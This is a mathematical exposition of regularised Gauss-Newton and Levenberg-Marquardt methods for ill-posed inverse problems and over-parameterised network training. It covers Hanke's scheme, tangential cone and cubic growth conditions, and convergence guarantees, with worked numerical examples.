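An inverse problem is the task of recovering a cause from its observed effect. Hydrologists, for example, measure the water level in wells to estimate how easily water flows through the sediment. The problem has the form F(x) = y, where x is the unknown cause, F is the physical model and y is the data. In network training, x is the weights, F(x) is the network's outputs and y is the targets. The residual is r = F(x) − y, and the Jacobian J is the derivative of F at x. The unknown is often a function, so x and y may have infinitely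 many components.

A simple example is recovering a function x(t) on the interval from 0 to 1 from its running integral, y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x(s)ds, by differentiating y. If the measurement adds an error of 0.01·sin(300t) to y, the recovered function changes by 3·cos(300t), whose amplitude is 300 times larger. The singular values of this F are 1/((k − ½)π) for k = 1, 2, 3, …. They accumulate at zero, so σ has no positive lower bound. When the function is represented on a finite grid, σ is positive, but every refinement of the grid makes it smaller.

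Problems with such an unstable inverse are called ill-posed, and fitting the data exactly is a bad aim for them. Suppose the measured data yδ differ from the exact data y by at most δ. There may be no x with F(x) = yδ, and any such x may be far from the true solution x†.

### Hanke's regularising scheme

Damping stabilises the iteration here, but the amount of damping, λ, matters. Martin Hanke (1997), in *A Regularizing Levenberg-Marquardt Scheme, with Applications to Inverse Groundwater Filtration Problems*, pointed out that the usual rules for choosing λ were designed to make Gauss-Newton converge from more starting points in well-posed problems, and do not handle instability. Hanke derived a rule by working out when a step moves x closer to the true solution.

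Let e = x† − x be the unknown step that would lead straight to x†, let r = F(x) − yδ, and let v = (JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹r, so that the Levenberg-Marquardt step is s = −Jᵀv. The linearised residual after the step is r + Js = λv. Expanding the squares and substituting this identity gives

‖x† − x‖² − ‖x† − (x + s)‖² ≥ 2‖v‖·(‖r + Js‖ − ‖r + Je‖).

The step therefore brings x closer to the true solution whenever the linearised residual is larger after the step than at the true solution. The undamped Gauss-Newton step makes this residual zero, so the inequality never guarantees that it brings x closer.

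A linear example with three unknowns shows the effect. Let F multiply the components of x by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The true solution is (1, 1, 1), and the exact data are (1, 0.1, 0.01). Suppose that the last measurement is wrong by 0.02, so that the data are (1, 0.1, −0.01). Starting from zero, Levenberg-Marquardt with λ = 0.01 gives:

| Steps | Residual | Distance from the true solution |
|---|---|---|
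| 0 | 1.005 | 1.732 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 1.127 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 1.050 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 1.037 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 1.041 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 1.630 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 |

The residual falls at every step, but the distance from the true solution falls for three steps and then rises. Numerical analysts call this semiconvergence. Because F is linear, r + Je is the measurement error, of length 0.02, and r + Js is the next residual. The inequality therefore guarantees progress in the first two steps, which leave residuals of 0.052 and 0.027, both above 0.02. The third step leaves 0.016, so the inequality does not guarantee progress there, although the distance still falls slightly.

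Hanke's scheme builds both lessons into its rules. At each step it chooses λ so that

‖r + Js‖ = ρ‖r‖,

where ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A step with ρ = 0.7 removes 30 per cent of the linearised residual and leaves the rest. The scheme stops at the first x for which ‖r‖ ≤ τδ, where τ is a fixed number greater than 1/ρ. This stopping rule is the discrepancy principle: once the residual is about as large as the noise, a better fit would mostly be a fit to the noise. In the example, τ = 1.5 would stop the iteration after two steps.

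For a nonlinear F, the linearisation error also contributes to r + Je. Hanke assumes that it satisfies

‖F(x̃) − F(x) − F′(x)(x̃ − x)‖ ≤ C‖x̃ − x‖·‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖

for all x and x̃ in a ball around x†, with a constant C. Then ‖r + Je‖ is at most δ + C‖e‖(‖r‖ + δ). Before the iteration stops, δ is less than ‖r‖/τ, so the whole expression stays below ρ‖r‖ if

‖x† − x‖ ≤ (ρτ − 1)/(C(1 + τ)).

If the starting point satisfies this bound, the first step shortens the distance to x†, so the next point satisfies the bound too, and so on until the scheme stops. *Convergence of Lebenberg-Marquard method for the Inverse Problem with an Interior Measurement* (2017) states the same starting radius for a different physical problem. This radius is 0.13/C when ρ = 0.7 and τ = 2. When the data are exact, the starting point only needs to be less than ρ/C from x†, and Hanke proves that the iteration then converges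 to a solution of F(x) = y.

For noisy data, Hanke's theorem shows that the scheme, started sufficiently close to x†, stops after finitely many steps, and that its final point converges to a solution as δ goes to zero. The number of steps grows only like |log δ|, because each step eventually multiplies the residual by about ρ. When ρ = 0.7, halving the noise adds about two steps. Hanke's scheme thus gives up the quadratic convergence of full Gauss-Newton steps in exchange for stability.

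The theorems also hold for any rule that keeps λ above Hanke's value and makes it vary continuously with the data. If τ is greater than 2, a constant λ larger than ‖J‖² everywhere near x† works, because such a step leaves at least half of the linearised residual.

### Pulling the iterates back towards the start

Bakushinskii proposed another remedy in 1992, the iteratively regularised Gauss-Newton method. Where Levenberg-Marquardt penalises the length of each step, this method penalises the distance of the new point from the starting point x₀. Each step minimises

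‖r + Js‖² + α‖x + s − x₀‖²,

which gives s = −(JᵀJ + αI)⁻¹(Jᵀr + α(x − x₀)). The positive number α follows a preset sequence that decreases to zero. The extra term α(x − x₀) keeps pulling the iterates back, which prevents small errors in the unstable directions from piling up over many steps.

*On convergence rates for the iteratively regularized Gauss-Newton method* proves that the method converges locally, given a smoothness condition on F, and provides stopping rules under which the iterates converge to the solution as the noise vanishes. The speed of that convergence depends on the solution. The usual assumption is a source condition, which requires

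x† − x₀ = F′(x†)ᵀω

for some ω. In the integration example, this means that x† − x₀ is the integral of ω from t to 1, so it must be differentiable and vanish at t = 1. More generally, the components of x† − x₀ along directions with small singular values must be small.

For a linear F with regularisation α, the penalty shifts the solution by at most √α‖ω‖/2, and the noise shifts it by at most δ/(2√α). Choosing α = δ/‖ω‖ balances these bounds and limits the total error to √(δ‖ω‖), so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the error bound by a factor of 10. Without a source condition, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Under closeness and smoothness assumptions on x†, the nonlinear method achieves the same rates as in the linear case.

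The assumptions on F and on x† can partly replace each other. According to *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025), a source condition makes structural assumptions on F unnecessary. Conversely, *Convergence and adaptive discretization of the IRGNM Tikhonov and the IRGNM Ivanov* (Kaltenbacher and Previatti de Souza, 2018) proves convergence under a structural assumption on F without a source condition, and therefore without rates.

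The method also has a flow, in which α becomes a function ε(t) that decreases to zero:

dx/dt = −(JᵀJ + ε(t)I)⁻¹(Jᵀr + ε(t)(x − x₀)).

Airapetyan, Ramm and Smirnova (1999), in *Continuous Analog of the Gauss-Newton Method*, added a regularising function to the Gauss-Newton flow for this purpose, proved a convergence theorem, and tested the method on a problem of inferring underground structure from gravity measurements. Ramm and Smirnova, in *Continuous regularized Gauss-Newton-type algorithm for nonlinear ill-posed equations*, avoided inverting a matrix at each moment by computing the inverse with a differential equation solved alongside the one for x. With noisy data, the stopping rule becomes a time at which to stop the flow.

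For an over-parameterised network, the source condition holds automatically at the interpolating solution x† nearest to x₀, provided that J has full row rank there. The difference x† − x₀ is perpendicular to the solution surface, so it has the form Jᵀω, with ‖ω‖ at most ‖x† − x₀‖/σ. The convergence theorems also need ω to be small, and if the Jacobian has Lipschitz constant L, the natural requirement is that L‖ω‖ is well below 1. Under the small-residual condition, x₀ is at most 2‖r₀‖/σ₀ from a solution, so this again amounts to making L‖r₀‖/σ₀² small.

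### The tangential cone condition

Hanke's assumption on the linearisation error is a strong form of the tangential cone condition, which Kaltenbacher, in *Methods for Inverse Problems*, credits to Hanke, Neubauer and Scherzer (1995). It reads

‖F(x̃) − F(x) − F′(x)(x̃ − x)‖ ≤ η‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖

for all x and x̃ in a ball, with a constant η below 1. The condition does not involve σ, which is why it suits ill-posed problems. An ordinary smoothness bound limits the linearisation error to a multiple of ‖x̃ − x‖². That is of little use here, because a large change in x may produce a tiny change in the output, and the linearisation error could then be much larger than the change that the linear model is supposed to predict.

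The condition remains in use. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On existence of a variational regularization parameter under Morozov's discrepancy principle*, studied methods that choose the amount of regularisation so that the residual lies between τ₁δ and τ₂δ. For a nonlinear F, the residual can jump as the regularisation changes, so there may be no suitable amount. They proved that one exists if τ₂ ≥ (3 + 2γ)τ₁, where γ is the constant in a tangential cone condition.

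The condition implies that, within the ball, the points with the same output as x are exactly those reached from x by moving in the null space of F′(x), so every solution set there is flat. If F(x̃) = F(x), the right-hand side is zero, so F′(x)(x̃ − x) = 0. Conversely, if F′(x)(x̃ − x) = 0, the inequality becomes ‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖ ≤ η‖F(x̃) − F(x)‖, which forces F(x̃) = F(x) because η < 1.

The groundwater problem has this property. In the steady state, the water level u and the diffusivity a of the sediment satisfy −div(a·grad u) = f, where f describes sources and sinks. For a fixed water level, the equation is linear in a, so all diffusivities that produce the same water level form a flat set. Hanke's proof uses the same structure. If a and ã produce the water levels u and ũ, the linearisation error w solves

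−div(a·grad w) = div((ã − a)·grad(ũ − u))

and is zero on the boundary. It vanishes when ũ = u. In two or three dimensions, Hanke shows that w satisfies the required bound, provided that the distance between a and ã also counts their first and second derivatives.

A two-weight model can behave in the same way. Let its weights be u and v, with u positive, and its output be o = v/u. The output solves u·o = v, which is linear in the weights for fixed o, so the weights that give a particular output lie on a straight line through the origin. Up to sign, the linearisation error equals the change in output multiplied by the relative change in u, so the model satisfies Hanke's assumption even though it is nonlinear.

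The product vu, the smallest network in the earlier examples, fails the condition. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give the output 1, so the true change between them is zero. The Jacobian at (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the linear model predicts a change of 1 − ½ = 0.5. The linearisation error is therefore −0.5, and no η satisfies 0.5 ≤ η·0. Shrinking the ball does not help, because between (1, 1) and (1.01, 1/1.01) the linearisation error is about −0.0001 and the permitted error is still zero.

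The same failure occurs in every network with ReLU activations, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, if training changes the weights on both sides of a hidden unit. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying a unit's output weight by t > 0 and dividing its input weights by t leaves every output unchanged. But if the unit contributes g to the output on some data point, the linear model predicts a change of g(t − 1)²/t. With g = 1 and t = 2, this is 0.5, as in the two-weight network. The tangential cone condition therefore fails in every ball around weights at which some unit contributes to some output. A very large width makes each unit's g small but not zero. If training changes only the output weights, the model is linear and the condition holds with η = 0.

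Levenberg-Marquardt can still converge when the condition fails. From (1, 1), it fits the two-weight network without difficulty. But Hanke's proof, which shows that the iterates keep approaching one fixed solution x†, no longer applies. On a curved solution surface, x can be almost on the surface and still far from x†, and the method then converges to a nearby solution instead.

A related condition survives. Scherzer, Hofmann and Nashed (2023), in *Newton's methods for solving linear inverse problems with neural network coders*, distinguish two ways in which the Jacobian may vary:

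J(x̃) = R·J(x) or J(x̃) = J(x)·R,

where in both cases ‖R − I‖ ≤ C‖x̃ − x‖. The first implies the tangential cone condition on a small enough ball, and it forces J(x) and J(x̃) to have the same null space whenever R is invertible. The second is the one that they recommend for Newton-type methods. It places no such restriction on the null spaces. If J(x) has full row rank, one can simply take

R = I + Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(J(x̃) − J(x)),

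where J without an argument means J(x). Multiplying by J(x) gives J(x̃), and the constant C is L/σ. An over-parameterised network thus satisfies the second condition wherever J has full row rank and is Lipschitz.

### Error bounds for curved solution sets

The way to repair Hanke's argument is to measure the distance to the whole solution set. Write d(x) for the distance from x to the nearest solution. A local error bound requires

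‖r(x)‖ ≥ c·d(x)

near some solution, with a positive constant c. Nobuo Yamashita and Masao Fukushima proved in 2001 that Levenberg-Marquardt with λ = ‖r‖² converges quadratically under this condition, without assuming that solutions are isolated or that J has full rank.

The proof mainly compares the step s with the step e to the nearest solution, which has length d. Let β be a bound on ‖J‖.

1. Since r vanishes at the nearest solution, ‖r + Je‖ ≤ Ld²/2. The step s minimises ‖r + Js‖² + λ‖s‖², so this quantity is at most L²d⁴/4 + λd².
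2. The error bound gives λ = ‖r‖² ≥ c²d². Dividing by λ shows that ‖s‖ is at most d·√(1 + L²/(4c²)), a fixed multiple of d.
3. Because ‖r‖ ≤ βd, λ is at most β²d², and ‖r + Js‖ is at most a constant times d².
4. The linearisation error of the step is at most L‖s‖²/2, which is also of order d². The new residual is therefore of order d², and by the error bound so is the new distance.

If d is small enough at the start, the distances shrink quadratically. The steps shrink with them, so the iterates stay near the start and converge to some solution. In the two-weight network with target 2, starting from (1, 1), this choice of λ gives residuals of size 1, 0.22, 0.0037 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. With λ fixed at 1, the residual after the second step is 0.045.

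Full row rank at a solution implies the error bound. By the argument behind the small-residual condition, a point with a small enough residual has an interpolating solution within 2‖r‖/σ, which is an error bound with c = σ/2. The error bound is a weaker condition, because repeating a data point makes σ zero but does not change the solution set, so an error bound that holds without the duplicate still holds. Behling, Gonçalves and Santos extended this type of analysis in 2019 to problems whose smallest possible residual is not zero.

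Hao, Hong and Jin (2024), in *Gauss Newton method for solving variational problems of PDEs*, use a similar idea for networks that solve differential equations. They call a zero of the gradient semiregular if the surrounding zeros form a smooth surface whose dimension equals that of the null space of the Hessian. An interpolating solution at which J has full row rank is semiregular, since both dimensions are p − n. They prove that the method converges superlinearly near semiregular zeros, under a further condition on the second-derivative terms that Gauss-Newton drops.

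None of these results involves a tangential cone condition or a source condition. They require starting close to the solution set, and the error bound applies only near that set. For the two-weight network, an error bound near the hyperbola does not cover (0, 0), where training can get stuck.

### Networks inside inverse problems

Scherzer and colleagues apply Gauss-Newton to a network that represents the unknown in an inverse problem. The network, or decoder, maps a parameter vector p to a function Ψ(p), such as an image, and a linear physical model F maps that function to data. The aim is to solve F(Ψ(p)) = y for p, which is a nonlinear equation even though F is linear.

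Their analysis uses a Newton-Mysovskii condition. Let N(p) = F(Ψ(p)), and let N′(p)† be the pseudo-inverse of its derivative. The condition is

‖N′(p)†(N′(q + t(p − q)) − N′(q))(p − q)‖ ≤ tC‖p − q‖²

for all p and q in a region and all t between 0 and 1. Since the pseudo-inverse comes first, the condition measures the change in the derivative by its effect on the parameters. If F is injective with dense range, and the partial derivatives of Ψ are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse is Ψ′(p)†F⁻¹. The factor F⁻¹ cancels the F in N′, so the constant C depends only on the network. The tiny singular values of F drop out altogether.

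Similarly, for over-parameterised networks, multiplying the residual by an invertible matrix A replaces J with AJ. If J has full row rank, A cancels and the Gauss-Newton step is still −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r. Weighting data points differently therefore does not change the iterates. It does change σ, L and ‖r₀‖, so the small-residual condition may hold for one weighting and fail for another. The Newton-Mysovskii condition does not depend on the weighting.

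Scherzer and colleagues prove that Gauss-Newton converges quadratically if it starts close enough to an exact solution. The proof requires the partial derivatives of Ψ with respect to all the parameters to be linearly independent functions. A network with one hidden layer, N units and d inputs has N(d + 2) of these derivatives. Earlier work had shown that the N derivatives with respect to the output weights are linearly independent at almost all parameters for many common activation functions. Scherzer and colleagues leave the independence of the full set as a conjecture. Independence fails at some parameters. For example, if a unit's output weight is zero, the derivatives with respect to its input weights and bias all vanish.

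This linear independence is full column rank, which an over-parameterised network on finitely many data points cannot have. The decoder theorem can assume it because y is a function with infinitely many components, while p has finitely many. The Newton-Mysovskii estimate also holds for networks with full row rank, with C = L/σ, but the conclusion that the iterates approach a particular solution does not.

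Frischauf, Scherzer and Shi (2024), in *Quadratic neural networks for solving inverse problems*, extended the theorem to shallow networks whose units respond to a quadratic function of the input, again assuming linear independence. They explain that deep networks are harder because it is difficult to tell when their derivatives are linearly independent. With two hidden layers, the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight is a sum of products, each containing the slope of the activation function at two different arguments. The theory also requires that the network can reproduce the data exactly. In their numerical tests, Gauss-Newton became arbitrarily slow when the network could not, and the instability of F mattered again.

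Over-parameterisation also appears in work on untrained networks, where there is no training set, only one noisy measurement y = Ax̄ + ε of an unknown signal x̄. The method adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed random input until A times the network's output matches y. *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau) analyses this method for gradient training with inertia, a flow in which the weights have momentum and friction. This is not a Gauss-Newton method, but the proof follows the same steps as the basic convergence argument. The weights must travel less than σ₀/(2L), where σ₀ and L now refer to the Jacobian of the network without A.

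If the initial weights satisfy this condition, the loss decays exponentially to zero. The guaranteed rate is σ₀σ_A/2 for the inertial flow and σ₀²σ_A²/4 for gradient flow, where σ_A is the smallest non-zero singular value of A. When σ₀σ_A = 0.01, the inertial flow's guaranteed rate is 200 times that of gradient flow. The discrete algorithm does not keep the full advantage, because its linear rate is not accelerated.

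The condition holds with high probability at a random initialisation if the one-hidden-layer network is wide enough. For a signal with N entries and n measurements, the required width grows like N³ + Nn², multiplied by a factor that depends strongly on how badly conditioned A is.

At zero loss the network has also fitted the noise, so Buskulic and colleagues give a time after which the output, multiplied by A, is within 2‖ε‖ of the noise-free data. Recovering the signal x̄ itself also requires assuming that the null space of A contains no directions in which the network's output can move near the best approximation to x̄. Otherwise different signals could produce the same measurement, and no training method could distinguish them.

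### The gap to training from a random start

Hanke's theorem assumes a solution x† and applies in a ball around it. At a random start, one does not know whether a solution is nearby. The small-residual condition avoids this problem because it involves only the start and its surroundings. Inverse-problem theory offers little help for starts far from a solution. *On an adaptive regularization for ill-posed nonlinear systems and its trust-region implementation* (2015) described its work as a first attempt at globally convergent methods for ill-posed problems and identified only one earlier approach. Guarantees from any starting point, such as the one for Nesterov's modified Gauss-Newton scheme, come from optimisation theory.

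In network training, σ can be positive but tiny, so instability is a matter of degree. In the earlier example of 10,000 random points in three dimensions, σ lies between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². In the linearised problem, an error of 0.01 in the targets along the worst direction would therefore move the Gauss-Newton solution by between 1 and 100. The theorems on exact fitting still apply if the residual is small enough, but the amplified error is still a reason to stop early.

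Theorems about over-parameterised training assume exact targets and conclude that the residual goes to zero. With δ = 0, Hanke's stopping rule never ends the iteration before it reaches a solution, so his scheme is also meant to reach zero residual. If the targets are noisy, the discrepancy principle would stop training at a residual of about τδ. This requires an estimate of the noise. In inverse problems the estimate often comes from the known accuracy of an instrument, but it is usually not available for a training set.

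The difference in geometry is the hardest to remove, because the tangential cone condition rules out the curved solution sets of ordinary networks, whatever their width. Local error bounds and full row rank both allow curved solution sets. Full row rank at the start, combined with a small residual, also guarantees that a solution exists, whereas local error bounds assume one.

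## Convergence from any starting point and the cubic growth condition

Optimisation theory provides guarantees that hold from every starting point, but they depend on changing the step. The Gauss-Newton step minimises the linearised residual ‖r + Js‖, but the true residual after the step can be much larger. This happens, for example, when the two-weight network f(v, u) = vu with target 2 starts at (0.1, 0.1). A safer step minimises an upper bound on the true residual that equals the current residual when s = 0. The minimum of this bound cannot exceed the current residual, so the true residual cannot increase, wherever the weights start.

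### Nesterov's upper bound

If the Jacobian has Lipschitz constant L, the linearisation error of a step s is at most L‖s‖²/2, so

‖r(w + s)‖ ≤ ‖r + Js‖ + (L/2)‖s‖².

Nesterov (2003), in *Modified Gauss-Newton scheme with worst-case guarantees for its global performance*, proposed the step that minimises the right-hand side. Unlike Levenberg's method, this approach does not square the norm of the residual. Nesterov argues that squaring the norm also squares the condition number of a linear system, and therefore the number of iterations on large problems.

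Setting the derivative to zero gives a Levenberg-Marquardt step with damping λ = L‖r + Js‖. Because λ depends on the step s, finding it requires a one-dimensional search. If ‖K⁻¹r‖ ≤ 1/L, which holds whenever ‖r‖ ≤ σ²/L, the damping is zero and the minimiser is exactly the Gauss-Newton step.

Nesterov's global rate requires a positive lower bound σ on the smallest singular value of Jᵀ over the whole level set, the set of weights whose residual is no larger than the initial one. In other words, J must have full row rank throughout the level set. Convergence then has two phases:

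- While ‖r‖ ≥ σ²/L, each step lowers ‖r‖ by at least σ²/(2L).
- After that, the next residual is at most L‖r‖²/(2σ²), so it at least halves at every step and the convergence is quadratic.

The proof compares the minimum of the upper bound with its value at a fraction t of the Gauss-Newton step. This partial step leaves a linearised residual of (1 − t)‖r‖ and has length at most t‖r‖/σ, so the bound is at most (1 − t)‖r‖ + Lt²‖r‖²/(2σ²). The t that minimises this expression is σ²/(L‖r‖) in the first phase and 1 in the second. Nesterov also proves that the iterates converge to an interpolating solution and that such a solution exists within 2‖r₀‖/σ of the start. The small-residual condition gives a similar distance, but Nesterov's result allows an initial residual of any size because the assumption on σ covers the whole level set.

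In the two-weight network, the theorem applies to every start with vu between 0 and 4. At (1, 1), which the small-residual condition excludes, the level set consists of the weights with vu between 1 and 3. On this set u² + v² is at least 2, so the theorem bounds the next residual by ¼, which is its exact value. At (0.1, 0.1), σ² is 0.02 and the guaranteed decrease is 0.01 per step, so the theorem allows about 200 steps for the first phase, but the method needs six. At (1, −1), the theorem does not apply because the level set contains the origin, where J is zero. Nesterov's step from (1, −1) lands on the origin, and the method stops with a residual of −2.

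For larger networks, a positive lower bound on σ over the whole level set is a severe requirement. A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and no biases can be widened without changing its outputs by splitting its hidden units into identical copies. The derivatives with respect to corresponding weights of identical copies are proportional, so the Jacobian of the widened network has rank at most k(d + 1). If k(d + 1) < n and the small network fits the data at least as well as the starting weights do, the level set contains a point with σ = 0. With 10,000 data points and 100 inputs, the lower bound can therefore hold only if the initial residual is smaller than any network with 99 hidden units can achieve.

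The proof uses σ only at the iterates, which suggests a local version. If σ stays above σ₀/2 along the path, the path is at most 4‖r₀‖/σ₀ long. With the Lipschitz bound on J, this gives the condition ‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀²/(8L), which is the small-residual condition with 8 in place of 4. So the guarantee of convergence from any starting point depends entirely on the global assumption about σ.

Nabou, Toma and Necoara (2025) extend the method to problems whose unknowns must stay in a convex set in *Modified projected Gauss-Newton method for constrained nonlinear least-squares*. They prove convergence to stationary points and apply the method to power flow in electrical grids.

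### Damping proportional to the residual

Yudin and Gasnikov (2021), in a Russian paper on a flexible modification of the Gauss-Newton method, loosened the upper bound to make the step explicit. For any positive τ, ‖r + Js‖ is at most τ/2 + ‖r + Js‖²/(2τ). Replacing the norm in Nesterov's bound with this expression gives a quadratic function of s, whose minimiser is the Levenberg-Marquardt step with λ = τL. Their preferred choice, τ = ‖r‖, comes from a later preprint by Nesterov and gives

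λ = L‖r‖.

If L is unknown, their algorithm starts with a low estimate, doubles it whenever the upper bound fails at the trial point, and halves it after a successful step.

The effect of one step follows from the quadratic function. Its minimum over s is ½‖r‖ + (λ/(2‖r‖))·rᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r, so the new residual satisfies

‖r₊‖ ≤ ‖r‖·(1 − σ²/(2(L‖r‖ + σ²))).

The bound gives a decrease of about σ²/(2L) per step when the residual is large, and halves the residual at each step when it is small. Near a solution, convergence is faster than this bound and is in fact quadratic. The linearised residual after the step is at most L‖r‖²/σ² and the linearisation error is at most half of that, so the new residual is at most 1.5·L‖r‖²/σ².

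Yudin and Gasnikov's global linear-rate theorem assumes that the smallest singular value of Jᵀ is at least a positive constant √μ. J therefore has full row rank, which is possible when p exceeds n. They write that this implies at most as many unknowns as equations, but the inequality is backwards. Zhang and colleagues made the same mistake. Yudin and Gasnikov later apply the assumption to problems with more unknowns than equations, and their introduction names over-parameterised models as the typical case in machine learning.

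Arbel and colleagues reject this analysis because it requires the smallest singular value of the Jacobian to be positive, which they say "can never occur in the over-parameterized regime". That is true if the condition means full column rank, but only that analysis's theorem on local quadratic convergence assumes full column rank, so the objection does not apply to its theorems on linear convergence.

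However, the row-rank assumption does fail for ordinary networks, for another reason. Yudin and Gasnikov require it on a convex set that contains the level set. Reordering a network's hidden units does not change its outputs, so the level set contains every reordering of the starting weights, and the convex set also contains their average. All hidden units are identical at this average, so the Jacobian of a one-hidden-layer network without biases has rank at most d + 1 there, and the assumption cannot hold if n is greater than d + 1. In the two-weight network, the average of the solutions (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2) is the origin.

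This defect is easy to repair. The one-step estimate uses σ only at the current weights, so a lower bound on σ along the iterates is enough for the linear rate. In practice, the question is again whether training preserves such a bound.

### Mishchenko's rule and the cubic growth condition

Another line of work started from Newton's method, which uses the full second derivative of the objective. Nesterov and Polyak (2003), in *Cubic regularization of a Newton scheme and its global performance*, gave it a global guarantee by using a cubic upper bound on the objective. If the Hessian is Lipschitz, the error of the second-order Taylor expansion for a step s is at most a constant times ‖s‖³. Minimising the expansion plus this cubic term gives a Newton step with damping λ proportional to ‖s‖.

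The cubic method needs a search at every step because the step's length is not known in advance. Hanzely, Pasechnyuk and colleagues (2022), in *A Damped Newton Method Achieves Global O(1/k^2) and Local Quadratic Convergence Rate*, review attempts to avoid this search. Damping proportional to the gradient norm, proposed in 2009, gave an explicit formula for the step but a much slower guaranteed convergence rate. Mishchenko (2021), in *Regularized Newton Method with Global O(1/k^2) Convergence*, made the damping proportional to the square root of the gradient norm and recovered the cubic method's rate.

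Mishchenko then carried the rule over to nonlinear least squares. The method is Levenberg-Marquardt with

λ = √(c‖Jᵀr‖),

where c is the constant in the cubic growth condition,

‖r(w + s)‖² ≤ ‖r + Js‖² + c‖s‖³ for all w and s.

Mishchenko had not found the condition in earlier literature and adopted it as the most likely least-squares counterpart of the cubic bound in Newton's method. The theorem also assumes a bounded Jacobian and a linearisation error of at most a constant times ‖s‖². The proof has four steps.

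1. A Levenberg-Marquardt step satisfies λ‖s‖ ≤ ‖Jᵀr‖, which equals λ²/c. So c‖s‖ ≤ λ.
2. The same step gives ‖r + Js‖² ≤ ‖r‖² − 2λ‖s‖².
3. By the cubic growth condition, the new squared residual is at most ‖r‖² − 2λ‖s‖² + c‖s‖³. Step 1 limits the last term to λ‖s‖², so the squared residual falls by at least λ‖s‖².
4. The sum of all these decreases is at most ‖r₀‖². If the next gradient is at least a fifth of the current one, ‖s‖ is at least a constant times ‖Jᵀr‖, and the decrease is at least a constant times ‖Jᵀr‖^(5/2). If the gradient shrinks more than fivefold at most steps, it soon becomes small anyway.

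The residual therefore never increases, and after k steps the smallest gradient norm so far is at most a constant times log k / k^(2/5). The logarithm accounts for occasional steps at which the gradient norm jumps, which can happen when the objective is not convex.

The theorem guarantees only a stationary point. If J has full row rank and σ stays above a positive constant, the loss also goes to zero, because ‖r‖ ≤ ‖Jᵀr‖/σ. The guaranteed rate is very slow, since log k / k^(2/5) is still 0.115 after 100,000 steps. The method is much faster near a solution where J has full row rank, because λ is at most a constant times ‖r‖^(1/2) there, and both the linearised residual and the linearisation error are at most a constant times ‖r‖^(3/2).

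The O(1/k²) rate in the title of Mishchenko's paper comes from a different theorem, which bounds the gap between the objective and its minimum for convex functions with a Lipschitz Hessian. The method in that theorem uses the true Hessian instead of JᵀJ. The rate does not apply to a network's squared error, which is not convex.

The table shows the size of the residual in the two-weight network from (0.1, 0.1), with L = 1 and c = 1.

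| Step | Gauss-Newton | Nesterov | λ = L‖r‖ | λ = √(c‖Jᵀr‖) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5.60 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.0023 |
| 6 | 0.00092 | 0.00012 | 0.00092 | 0.00004 |

All three damped methods avoid the jump to 99. Mishchenko's rule is fastest here because the small initial gradient keeps the damping light.

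### Why the condition fails for networks

Arbel and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the cubic growth condition holds for the networks they study. The condition fails, except in trivial cases, for any network with a linear output layer if training also changes the hidden weights.

The reason is that Gauss-Newton drops part of the second derivative. For small s,

‖r(w + s)‖² = ‖r + Js‖² + sᵀ(Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ)s + terms of order ‖s‖³.

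If the matrix Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ has a positive eigenvalue, the middle term along its eigenvector is a positive multiple of ‖s‖². For any c, this exceeds c‖s‖³ when s is small enough, so the condition requires that the matrix have no positive eigenvalue at any weight vector. Newton's method avoids this problem because its quadratic model includes the full second derivative, which leaves only a cubic error.

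For the two-weight network, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and r in both off-diagonal positions. Its eigenvalues are r and −r, so one is positive wherever the residual is not zero. At (1, 1), moving to (1 + t, 1 − t) leaves the linearised residual at −1, while the true residual becomes −1 − t². The squared residual exceeds its linearised value by 2t² + t⁴, and ‖s‖³ is about 2.83t³. The inequality holds only if c is at least 7.1 at t = 0.1 and 71 at t = 0.01, and the required c grows without limit as t goes to zero.

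Now take a network with one hidden layer and output Σⱼ vⱼφ(uⱼ·x), where φ is the activation function and training changes both the vⱼ and the uⱼ. The output is linear in the weights vⱼ, so the diagonal entries of Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ for these weights are zero. A symmetric matrix without positive eigenvalues can have a zero on its diagonal only if the rest of that row is also zero. The row for vⱼ contains the cross terms with uⱼ, so the condition requires

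Σᵢ rᵢφ′(uⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ = 0 for every unit j.

The left side multiplied by vⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to uⱼ. The cubic growth condition therefore fails at every weight vector where the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is non-zero. The same argument works for deeper networks, with the weights of all earlier layers in place of the uⱼ, and for outputs scaled by 1/√m or 1/m. For ReLU networks, the argument applies wherever no hidden unit has an input of exactly zero on a data point. If training changes only the output weights, the model is linear in those weights and the condition holds with c = 0.

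The failure can prevent training from converging to a stationary point. From (1, −1) with c = 1, Mishchenko's rule moves the two-weight network to (0.261, −0.261) and then to (−0.273, 0.273). The size of the residual rises from 2.068 to 2.075 in the second step, which the theorem would rule out. The weights then settle into alternating between (0.270, −0.270) and (−0.270, 0.270), where the gradient norm is 0.79. A larger c makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them, and the gradient norm on the cycle is about 1/c.

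This happens because the damping goes to zero with the gradient, while the dropped terms Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ do not at a stationary point where the residual is large. With λ = L‖r‖, the damping stays at about 2 near the origin. From (1, −1), Yudin and Gasnikov's method lowers the residual at every step and converges to the origin. It also fails to fit the data, but this agrees with the theory.

### The inequality along Levenberg-Marquardt steps

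Mishchenko's proof uses the cubic growth condition only once, in step 3, to compare successive iterates. The condition therefore has to hold only for the steps the algorithm takes, and full row rank is enough to guarantee it for those steps.

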